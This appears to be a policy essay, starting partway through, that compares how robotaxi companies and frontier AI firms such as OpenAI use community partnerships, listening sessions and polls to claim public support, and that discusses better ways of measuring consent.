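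Political conditions also became less favourable to the bill. Janeese Lewis George, a council member running for mayor with the endorsement of a prominent local union, said in February that the city wasn't ready. In October she called it irresponsible to rush legalisation during a "jobs crisis", according to *JLG* by the local blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026), which described her as the presumptive next mayor. Council members had reason to consider her position because they would probably be working with her as mayor from January.

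DC's autonomous vehicle bill failed when the committee deadlocked on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Job losses and public safety dominated the debate (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). Wheelchair users had a separate objection. An official from the city's Office of Disability Rights pointed out at the hearing that the original bill's only accessibility requirement concerned the app, and Kagan-Kans found that the word "wheelchair" did not appear in that version.

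The bill failed on a tie, one vote short of passing. Waymo's supporters may have helped it get that close, but the same members might have voted for it without hearing from any of them.

### New York

In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a budget that would have let towns and cities outside New York City opt in to robotaxi trials, with companies paying a $1 million fee. She withdrew the robotaxi plan in February, and her office confirmed this to reporters on the 19th, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). Waymo's separate permit to test cars in New York City with a person in the driver's seat lapsed in March.

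Hochul's office said that "the support was not there", including in the legislature. Upstate, a business group and disability advocates backed the plan because they thought robotaxis could fill gaps in public transport. Labour unions, street safety advocates and some lawmakers were sceptical. The opt-in rule should have removed any grounds for complaint that the state was overriding local governments, so other objections, especially about jobs, probably mattered more.

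The early retreat surprised even close observers of state politics. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) quotes a strategist who considered it "almost unprecedented" for a governor to drop her own initiative so early. One opponent in the Assembly said she and her colleagues hadn't yet discussed the plan as a group. The decisive conversations probably took place in private and left no public record. Hochul was up for re-election that November, which may have given unions more influence than usual.

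### The opponents' coalitions

In 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, helped to block robotaxi bills in much of the country over jobs, road safety and local control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). By May, bills had stalled in at least eight states. These unions represent people who could lose work, so their opposition is sincere, but it isn't a neutral judgment about safety. Bill Davis, who leads a D.C. Teamsters local whose members include professional drivers, accused technology companies of trying to "steamroll cities" at the expense of professional drivers and of people who want safer streets. Crash data are better evidence than a union's position on whether robotaxis make streets less safe.

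Uber also has a stake in slowing Waymo down. It has robotaxi plans and is lobbying for laws that would require networks to combine robotaxis with human drivers, Axios reported. Such a rule would favor Uber because it already has drivers and Waymo would have to recruit them, which would be expensive.

In New York, the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, welcomed Hochul's decision and backed a proposed ban on robotaxis. Uber's money may help the guild to be heard, but its members had their own reasons to object long before this dispute. The guild also went further than Uber, since a ban would keep out the robotaxis that Uber wants to offer alongside human drivers. This suggests that the guild wasn't simply repeating Uber's policy. If Uber applies to run robotaxis in New York, the guild would have to choose between its members and its funder, which would be a better test of its independence.

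Uber's largest known spending in the New York story was more than $3 million on advertisements for Hochul's proposal to cut car insurance costs. Its chief executive has also donated to her campaign. These links gave Uber access to the governor, but they don't show that it asked her to drop the robotaxi plan. Showing that would require records of meetings or testimony from someone who attended them. It would also help to know how much Uber gives the guild.

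### States where robotaxis won

Kagan-Kans reports that Texas, Florida, Arizona and Georgia have welcomed robotaxis, while states and cities run by Democrats have generally been slower, except in California and Colorado. This difference is hard to attribute to Waymo's disability partners, because most are national organisations that support the same technology everywhere, so they were just as available to Waymo in Maryland as in Texas.

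Union strength may be a better explanation. The four welcoming states all have "right-to-work" laws, which forbid unions to require fees from the workers they represent, and so does Nevada, which approved three robotaxi companies in August. Robotaxi bills failed or stalled in New York, Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Illinois, and of those eight states only Virginia has such a law. But right-to-work laws are more common in states where Republicans are strong, and Republican legislators may favour robotaxis for other reasons. California and Colorado also allow robotaxis, and neither has a right-to-work law.

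The chief executive of SouthWest Transit, a public transport agency, testified for the Minnesota bill in March, but it stalled in committee, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Minnesota's move to autonomous vehicles stalls in transportation committee*. In Maryland, Waymo had announced plans for Baltimore before lawmakers ended their session without authorising the service. According to The Banner, it would make little sense for the company to build a depot and hire staff there until the state allows driverless rides. The jobs a robotaxi company can offer therefore come only after approval, while drivers already have jobs to defend.

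No robotaxi company was carrying passengers in South Dakota when the state barred its cities from regulating driverless cars in 2024, so a local partnership probably doesn't explain the law. Such laws can stop cities from requiring accessible robotaxis. Missouri's House Bill 2069 would have raised the same problem, but Axios lists Missouri among the states where robotaxi legislation failed in 2026.

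San Diego has little control over robotaxis because California state agencies issue the permits. In September 2026, its council passed a resolution asking for more local control and stronger safeguards. The request followed months of news about driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). Incidents like these can turn a council against robotaxis no matter what the company gives to local groups.

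Massachusetts has had a more basic argument about whether robotaxis may run without a person in the driver's seat. In 2025 Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving car, which the Teamsters favoured. The rule would have made Waymo pay for both the technology and an operator. Because this was only a proposal, Massachusetts isn't yet evidence for either side.

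### Comparing the outcomes

The table sets five disputes side by side. "Support" includes groups with no known financial tie to a company.

| Place and date | Partnerships and support | Opposition | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, August 2023 | Disability and older people's groups, two union locals | Most unions, taxi drivers, the city government | State commission | Paid driverless rides approved, 3 to 1 |
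| New York State outside New York City, February 2026 | Upstate business group, disability advocates | Unions, some lawmakers, the Uber-supported drivers' guild | Governor, who needed the legislature's agreement | Proposal withdrawn |
| Las Vegas area, August 2026 | Waymo's national disability network | A wheelchair user's petition after the decision | State transportation authority | Three companies approved |
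| San Diego, September 2026 | Waymo's national disability network | City council, with concerns from its accessibility board | State agencies | Council resolution with no power over permits |
| Washington, D.C., November 2026 | Blind people, business and community groups, a joint event with a newspaper | Unions, ride-hailing drivers, some wheelchair users | Council committee | Bill failed |

In these cases, the companies won when a state agency could issue a permit under an existing law, and lost when elected politicians had to change the law. This makes sense because a company that needs a new law has to get through every committee and vote, and its opponents can block it at any of them. In D.C. and New York, opponents only needed the law to stay the same. In San Francisco, the state already had a permit system, so the unions and the city needed the commission to deny a permit. Unions also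 have less influence over appointed commissioners, who don't have to run for reelection.

The explanation doesn't cover every state, since some legislatures, such as South Dakota's, did pass new laws. The five cases also aren't a fair sample, because they are disputes that attracted reporters. An approval in a city where nobody objected would be less likely to appear.

The two clear losses are only weak evidence that partnerships are useless. Suppose partners would raise the chance of approval from 20 to 40 percent in both D.C. and New York. Waymo would still lose both 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) if partners made no difference. Someone who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability that partners made no difference at 64 percent. The losses do show that support from disability groups doesn't guarantee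 approval.

### Do partnerships head off regulation?

In the robotaxi disputes, the company often needs the government to pass a law, so the claim that partnerships prevent regulation doesn't fit these cases well. Waymo wanted D.C. to regulate robotaxis, but without a tight limit on their number. After two years of work in the city, it still faced a bill that included a limit, heavy fees and a delay of more than a year.

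Uber already operates in D.C., so its experience there is a more direct test. Uber sponsored a project run by the disability group AAPD, but AAPD still supported tougher rules on accessible rides, and the council approved them in a first vote. The sponsorship might still have softened AAPD's demands in private.

State preemption is the strongest example of a company avoiding local regulation, and the evidence connects it more closely to lobbying state legislators than to giving to community groups. A community partner can still help by testifying in the state capital. To show that the testimony mattered, a researcher would need to find legislators who changed their votes or amendments after hearing it.

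### Do partnerships matter mainly when no organised group stands to lose?

D.C. and New York fit this second claim. Waymo could offer blind people a service they wanted, but it couldn't give drivers anything worth as much as their jobs. San Francisco doesn't fit, because Waymo and Cruise won there despite organised opposition. Cruise's labour agreements with two union locals suggest that a company can also divide its opponents by offering some of them benefits.

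If no organised group stands to lose, the company will probably get its approval without any partners, so partnerships should matter most in close decisions, where a few officials are undecided and opponents might be able to block the project but aren't certain to. Opposition can also form late. People living near a proposed data center, for example, may not be organised until they hear about the project.

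D.C. could provide a better test if the council takes up robotaxis again in 2027. Suppose Waymo keeps the same partners and public arguments, but the new bill gives displaced drivers much more money and requires wheelchair-accessible service from the first day. If the unions then drop their opposition and the bill passes, compensation would explain the result better than community support. If the terms stay the same and the bill passes after Waymo recruits new local partners, there would be stronger evidence that partnerships influenced the council, though a researcher would first have to rule out the new mayor and council members as the cause.

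## Judging claims of public support for frontier AI

Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the services that run on them) also fund partner organisations and hold listening sessions, so most of the checks for robotaxi companies apply to them too. For example, readers can check when a company made a grant to a teachers' union, and company money weakens an endorsement of a chatbot as much as an endorsement of a robotaxi. The main difference is who the decision affects.

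Most of the people a robotaxi affects live in the same city, including its passengers, the drivers who lose work to it and the pedestrians it might hit. San Francisco had no vote on Waymo's permit, but it was clear which residents to ask. A company can release a frontier model in most of the world on the same day without a hearing before any city council. A town that hosts a data center can bargain over noise and water, but not over how people elsewhere will use the model.

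The most serious harms can reach people who have no connection with the company. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used AI and may live in a country where the company has no partners. A pedestrian in a robotaxi crash may not be a customer either, but can at least complain to a regulator with power over the cars on that street.

Mistakes with frontier AI can also be harder to undo. California got Cruise's driverless cars off its roads by suspending the company's permits. An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall the copies. Regulators have no equivalent of crashes per mile for a disaster that hasn't happened yet, so they have to rely more on judgement. A company therefore has more to gain by persuading them that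 the public is on its side.

### Four kinds of support

A person can use a company's product, welcome a local benefit, trust the company or consent to the release of its models without doing any of the others. A teacher might plan lessons with ChatGPT because it saves an hour a day, and be glad of free AI training from the union, but not trust OpenAI with pupils' data and want the next model held back until outsiders have tested it. OpenAI could truthfully count this teacher as a user, a trained educator and a member of a partner organisation, even though the teacher opposes its plans for the next model.

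Use is the easiest of the four to measure. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, reports that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots and 24 percent use them every day. Trust is lower. In the same survey, 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025.

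Consent is the hardest to measure because pollsters usually ask about the pace of AI development or about regulation. The answers show what conditions people want in general, but not whether they would accept the release of a particular model with known risks.

### What the newest polls find

Americans have become slightly more worried about AI over the past year, according to answers to a question that Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks in the same words. Most also think AI is developing too fast, Labow (2026) reports for the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. Two more polls cover regulation: *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Navigator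 Research, a progressive polling project.

| Subject | Date and American sample | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of chatbots | February 2026, 5,119 adults | 49% use them, 51% don't | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Feelings about more AI in daily life | June 2026, 3,488 adults | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both | Pew Research Center |
| Harm and good | 2026, adults | 39% more harm than good, 9% more good than harm, 52% equal | Gallup |
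| Pace of development | September 2026, 2,140 adults | 64% too fast, 8% too slow | Labow |
| Government regulation so far | 2026, adults | 65% too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Future regulation | October 2026 | 66% want more, 12% want less | Navigator Research |

The result on pace doesn't depend much on how pollsters ask. In February, Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did, but 63 percent still said AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. The undecided matter more to the share who say AI is advancing too slowly, which was only 2 percent in Pew's poll.

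AP-NORC gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, although the usual formula for a random sample of 2,140 people gives about 2.1. The margin is larger because pollsters give some answers more weight than others to make the sample match the population, which makes the results less precise. The poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people. That is still easily precise enough to show that a majority thinks AI is developing too fast.

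Polls are less clear about how much people care. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll's sponsor had no obvious reason to publicise that result, because it was launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against. In Navigator Research's October poll, 21 percent put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on, up from 7 percent in December 2025, while 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. A politician could therefore ignore a two-thirds majority on AI without losing many votes, though the risk is growing.

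American results don't carry over to other countries. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries, and in the median country 34 percent were more concerned than excited about AI. The American figure that June was 50 percent. An AI company could find more favorable opinion outside the United States. Critics who quote American polls as the view of "the public" are generalizing from too narrow a group, as is a company that quotes its Californian partners.

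### Why people use AI and still want stricter rules

Most frequent users of AI want more regulation of it, even though AI companies sometimes cite their huge numbers of users as a sign of public approval. In Navigator Research's poll, 62 percent of frequent users want more regulation, compared with 66 percent of all respondents. So do 57 percent of people who say they love the technology.

Heavy users of AI have a better opinion of it than non-users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 23 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 11 percent of non-users. Still, 34 percent of heavy users expected a negative effect. As with robotaxi passengers, optimists may be more likely to become heavy users, so the gap doesn't show that using AI improves people's opinion of it.

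Many people seem to think AI is useful to them but bad for society. In Pew's February survey, 30 percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. But 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16 percent expected a positive one. Some people also have little choice about using AI, because their employer expects it or their competitors already use it.

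Someone can use a product and vote to restrict it without contradiction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of a million users gains $100 a year from a chatbot, and that each person's use causes $150 of harm a year, spread evenly among them all. Someone who quits loses $100 and avoids almost none of the harm, so everyone keeps using it. Each user then gains $100 but suffers $150 of harm, a net loss of $50. A safety rule that removed the harm at a cost of $20 each would make them all better off. They would vote for it while continuing to use the chatbot, for much the same reason that drivers support speed limits.

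In June 2026, likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards both to no regulation (78 to 8 percent) and to a ban on more powerful systems (66 to 21 percent), according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. Neither the companies nor campaigners who want to stop AI development can claim this majority's support. The institute campaigns for AI safety and wrote the questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

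### The teachers' AI academy

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction in July 2025. *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (Klein, 2025) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $23 million over five years. OpenAI promised $10 million of this, with $8 million in cash and $2 million in engineering support, computing access and technical guidance. The academy aims to give free training to 400,000 educators, about one in ten American teachers. Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) described it as a possible national model for teaching with AI.

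The pledge is small for such a large target:

$23,000,000 / 400,000 = $57.50 per teacher

The programme's funding has to cover a building in New York City as well as the teaching, so most teachers will probably get a short course. The companies may get good value. If each trained teacher has 25 pupils, the programme will reach the classrooms of 10 million children, and OpenAI will have paid about $1 per child. OpenAI can benefit from teachers' familiarity with its products without selling anything during the training.

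The union gets training that many members need because their pupils already use chatbots, and it may gain some influence over how companies design classroom tools. Its president, Randi Weingarten, kept some distance from the funders at the launch. According to Education International, a global federation of teachers' unions, Weingarten spoke of "tremendous promise but huge challenges" and called for "commonsense guardrails". This criticism is mild, and the companies would say much the same. The union would show more independence by opposing one of its funders on something that could cost that funder money, such as a school district's contract or a state bill on pupils' data.

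OpenAI also benefited from the partnership in September 2025, when it listed the AFT among the groups whose views had shaped its $50 million fund for nonprofits. By signing up to learn about chatbots, teachers had not endorsed OpenAI's philanthropy, restructuring or models.

The academy planned to start with New York City teachers in fall 2025 and then expand across the country. To reach 400,000 teachers in five years, it has to train an average of 80,000 a year. A union member can check on it by asking how many teachers have finished a course, how much of the pledged money has arrived, and whether the lessons cover products from companies that don't fund the academy.

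### OpenAI's child-safety measure with Common Sense Media

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, fought OpenAI over a child-safety bill shortly before the two agreed on a joint ballot measure. In 2025 the group co-sponsored the California bill to protect children from harmful chatbots, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then each planned a ballot measure for November 2026. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on what AI systems children could use.

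On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a single measure, which Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written. The measure would require companies to use technology to identify children, give parents control over their children's use of AI, and stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent on them. It would also ban advertising aimed at children. OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million on getting the measure onto the ballot, according to two unnamed people cited in an article that MEXC republished. The article doesn't mention a payment to Common Sense Media.

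OpenAI accepted more regulation than its own measure proposed. In exchange, Common Sense Media dropped a ban on phones in schools and, more importantly, a clause that would have let parents and children sue large AI companies. OpenAI had good reason to care about that clause, because at least seven families had sued it over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. The trade resembles a community benefits agreement in which residents gain protections by promising not to sue.

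An advocate who cared only about children could have made the same deal. Suppose Common Sense Media gave its own version a 40 percent chance of passing against a well-funded rival, and the joint version an 80 percent chance. If it valued its own version at 10 and the weaker joint version at 6, the expected value would be 4 for fighting and 4.8 for compromising. If it gave its own version a 50 percent chance, the expected value of fighting would rise to 5, making that the better choice. So the compromise alone doesn't show that OpenAI had captured the group. The group's internal polling from December 2025 would be much better evidence, because it would show what the group thought its chances were.

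LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that several other child-safety groups said the measure's protections were too weak. In March 2026 a coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative. It objected that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue, and that it let companies write the rules for harms they had caused (EPIC, 2026). OpenAI had one respected partner for the measure, but it couldn't claim the support of child-safety advocates in general.

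An official judging the deal by its results should compare California's current rules on children and chatbots with the 2025 bill and the two original ballot measures. If the rules include the right to sue, the deal didn't protect OpenAI from that provision. If they closely match the joint measure, the official still has to ask whether legislators would have passed stronger rules without the deal.

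### Did OpenAI hear from seven million Americans?

The seven million figure comes from the work of OpenAI's 2025 commission on philanthropy. Its five members, who included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, held seven community listening sessions, invited written submissions and spoke privately with others. When OpenAI opened applications for its fund that September, *A People-First AI Fund* (OpenAI, 2025) said the fund reflected feedback from "100+ organizations and 500+ individuals representing over 7 million Americans". The six questions help to assess this claim.

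The timing suited OpenAI, which published the seven million figure on 8 September, while the two state attorneys general were still considering its restructuring plan. Fortune (2025) had pointed out in April that the company was recruiting prominent advisers just when it needed support for the restructuring. The figure may still be right, but the timing is a reason to check it carefully.

There is little sign that the consultation changed participants' positions. The organisations that the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) lists as consulted include the critical research group AI Now, as well as the San Francisco Foundation, the California Endowment and the Omidyar Network, all three of which had asked California's attorney general to act over the restructuring. The commission deserves credit for inviting critics, but their presence means that the list is not a list of supporters. If OpenAI's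 figure of seven million includes people whom these groups represent, the critics' participation made that figure larger.

Participants' organisations stood to gain. The commission recommended emergency grants for community groups, and OpenAI announced its $50 million fund in the same month as the report. The money went to a few hundred nonprofits; divided among seven million people, it would have been about $7 each. OpenAI might have created a fund without holding any sessions, so how much the sessions added is uncertain.

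Participants can't enforce the recommendations in the commission's report, many of which describe what the nonprofit "could" or "may" do. In its response, OpenAI's board thanked the commissioners and called their findings independent, but did not promise to adopt the recommendations. The commission also proposed an independent public report card after a year, which would at least have let participants see what OpenAI had done with their advice.

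The fifth question, whether the speakers represent the people affected, is the most important here. The commission wrote that "these institutions represent over 7 million Americans", so the number refers to the 100 organisations. OpenAI's version combines the organisations and the individuals, so a hurried reader could easily think that 500 people had spoken for seven million.

The commission doesn't explain how it reached seven million. An organisation might count its members, its clients or everyone in its area. A union's members can vote out its leaders, but a food bank's clients never chose it to speak for them about AI. Some people may also be counted more than once, because the list includes both a state labour federation and several local unions. If the average person were counted 1.4 times, the total would be five million people. Most of the organisations are in California, and the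 commissioners were hearing partly from people they already knew, such as those at the Dolores Huerta Foundation.

Even seven million different people would be only about 2 percent of Americans, but that isn't the main weakness. A random sample of 500 would represent the country much better. For a question on which opinion is evenly divided, its 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

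If 60 percent of the sample wanted independent safety tests before a model's release, the true figure would probably be between about 56 and 64 percent. The size of the population hardly matters, so the same 500 respondents could represent seven million people or 340 million. Weighting would widen the margin, to about 6 points with the same loss of precision as in the AP-NORC poll.

The formula doesn't apply to the 500 people in the listening sessions, because the commission and its contacts chose whom to invite. Suppose that 40 percent of the public would welcome OpenAI's plans, and that people who welcome them are twice as likely to attend. The share of supporters in the room would be:

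(0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = 57 percent

Inviting 50,000 people in the same way would still give 57 percent. If critics were more eager to attend, the figure could understate support instead.

Listening sessions can still produce ideas that a pollster wouldn't think to ask about. Hugo Morales of Radio Bilingüe suggested using AI to help young people learn their native languages. Someone in rural northern California asked whether people could receive a share of the money companies make from their data. The report also records complaints that consultation often comes after decisions have been made, and scepticism in some communities about the commission itself. But the sessions were about how OpenAI's nonprofit should spend money and stay accountable, so even unanimous enthusiasm would not have shown consent to the release of OpenAI's models.

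Finally, only the officials' records could show whether the consultation changed the government's decision. The attorneys general approved the restructuring in October 2025, with conditions, and the nonprofit kept control of the company, which it would have lost under the original plan. The commission had supported strong oversight by the attorneys general, so it may have helped bring about those conditions. It may also have reassured officials enough to approve a plan they would otherwise have blocked. But the coalition of nonprofits and its lawyers were also pressing the attorneys general, who had their own legal reasons to protect charitable assets.

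OpenAI's claim therefore supports only the conclusion that the company paid for, or at least organised, a serious consultation that reached many Californian nonprofits, including some of its opponents. A fairer statement would have been less impressive but could not have been mistaken for a poll: "The commission heard from about 500 people, mostly through Californian organisations, and some of those organisations oppose our restructuring."

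### The companies' reply

AI companies can fairly object that this kind of scrutiny treats their partners as naive. Teachers know their pupils use chatbots, and a union that refused the training money would leave its members to manage alone. Common Sense Media had spent years arguing with technology companies and understood what it was signing. The commissioners also took steps to protect their independence. One of them, Daniel Zingale, told Newsday that they had chosen not to deal with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, although they met senior engineers.

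The companies can add that consulting no one would be worse, because they would still release their models but would know less about the people who use them. A random sample is also a poor source of specialist knowledge, since few of 500 randomly chosen adults would know how a chatbot can harm a 13-year-old or what a teacher needs in the classroom.

This is a good defence of consulting and even paying partners, because small nonprofits can't afford to give away weeks of staff time. It doesn't justify treating the partners' cooperation as everyone else's consent. A competent adult can accept a risk to themselves in exchange for something they need, but can't accept it for a hospital patient in another country. Critics' coalitions can't speak for that patient either. The groups that signed the letter against the child-safety measure may have been right about its flaws, but the public hadn't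 elected them.

### What better evidence would look like

A company that wants others to believe its claims can start by publishing how much it pays each partner and when, what share of the partner's budget it provides, and any limits on criticism. The AFT academy is better than most on disclosure because OpenAI has published its contribution. For the listening sessions, a spreadsheet showing how each organisation contributed to the seven million would resolve most questions about double counting.

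To learn what the public thinks, the company could pay an independent pollster and agree in advance to publish the full questionnaire and all the results. The poll should include people who don't use AI and people in several countries where the company plans to release the model. The company could also let a critic write some of the questions, so that neither side could easily dismiss the result if both sets of questions got similar answers.

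In ordinary polls, people often answer questions about a technology they have barely thought about. A deliberative poll tries to fix this. The organisers ask a random sample for their opinions, then give participants balanced briefing material and time to question experts from both sides. Participants discuss the issue in small groups and answer the same questions again. A control group answers both times without the discussions, so the organisers can tell whether something in the news changed people's minds. If support for releasing a model rose from 40 to 55 percent among participants and from 40 to 41 percent in the control group, the process probably accounts for 14 of the 15 points.

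The method can go wrong if the company chooses the experts or writes the briefing, or if only people with free weekends agree to take part. An independent organiser could publish the briefing for both sides to check, and pay participants for their time, childcare and travel. The result would show what people think after learning about the issue, which may differ from what the public thinks now, so officials should look at both.

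Poll questions about specific safeguards are more useful than questions about AI in general. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 percent of American adults wanted companies to disclose safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent reviews before release, and 80 percent thought the federal government should be able to block a risky system. Only 9 percent thought rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

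Almost everyone will agree to a safeguard if the question mentions no downside. In 2025 Gallup asked about a trade-off, and 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. People may still underestimate the harm from slower development, such as delayed medical treatments. In Navigator Research's poll, half of the respondents chose health and science as one of the two things about AI that made them most hopeful.

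People's answers also depend on the task and on who checks the work. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims. They largely wanted a human to review the AI's work, and 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. A company could truthfully report that patients are open to AI in healthcare, but a hospital that used that claim to justify removing human review would be ignoring the condition on which many of them accepted AI.

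A poll about a frontier model could be just as specific. Suppose independent testers have found that a new model can break into hospital networks, and its developer says its safeguards block nearly all requests to do so. A pollster could describe the remaining risk and the expected benefits, and ask whether the company should release the model now, release it only to vetted users, or wait for stronger safeguards. A regulator could weigh the answers against the technical evidence, and they would be more useful if the sample included people in countries where the company has no customers.
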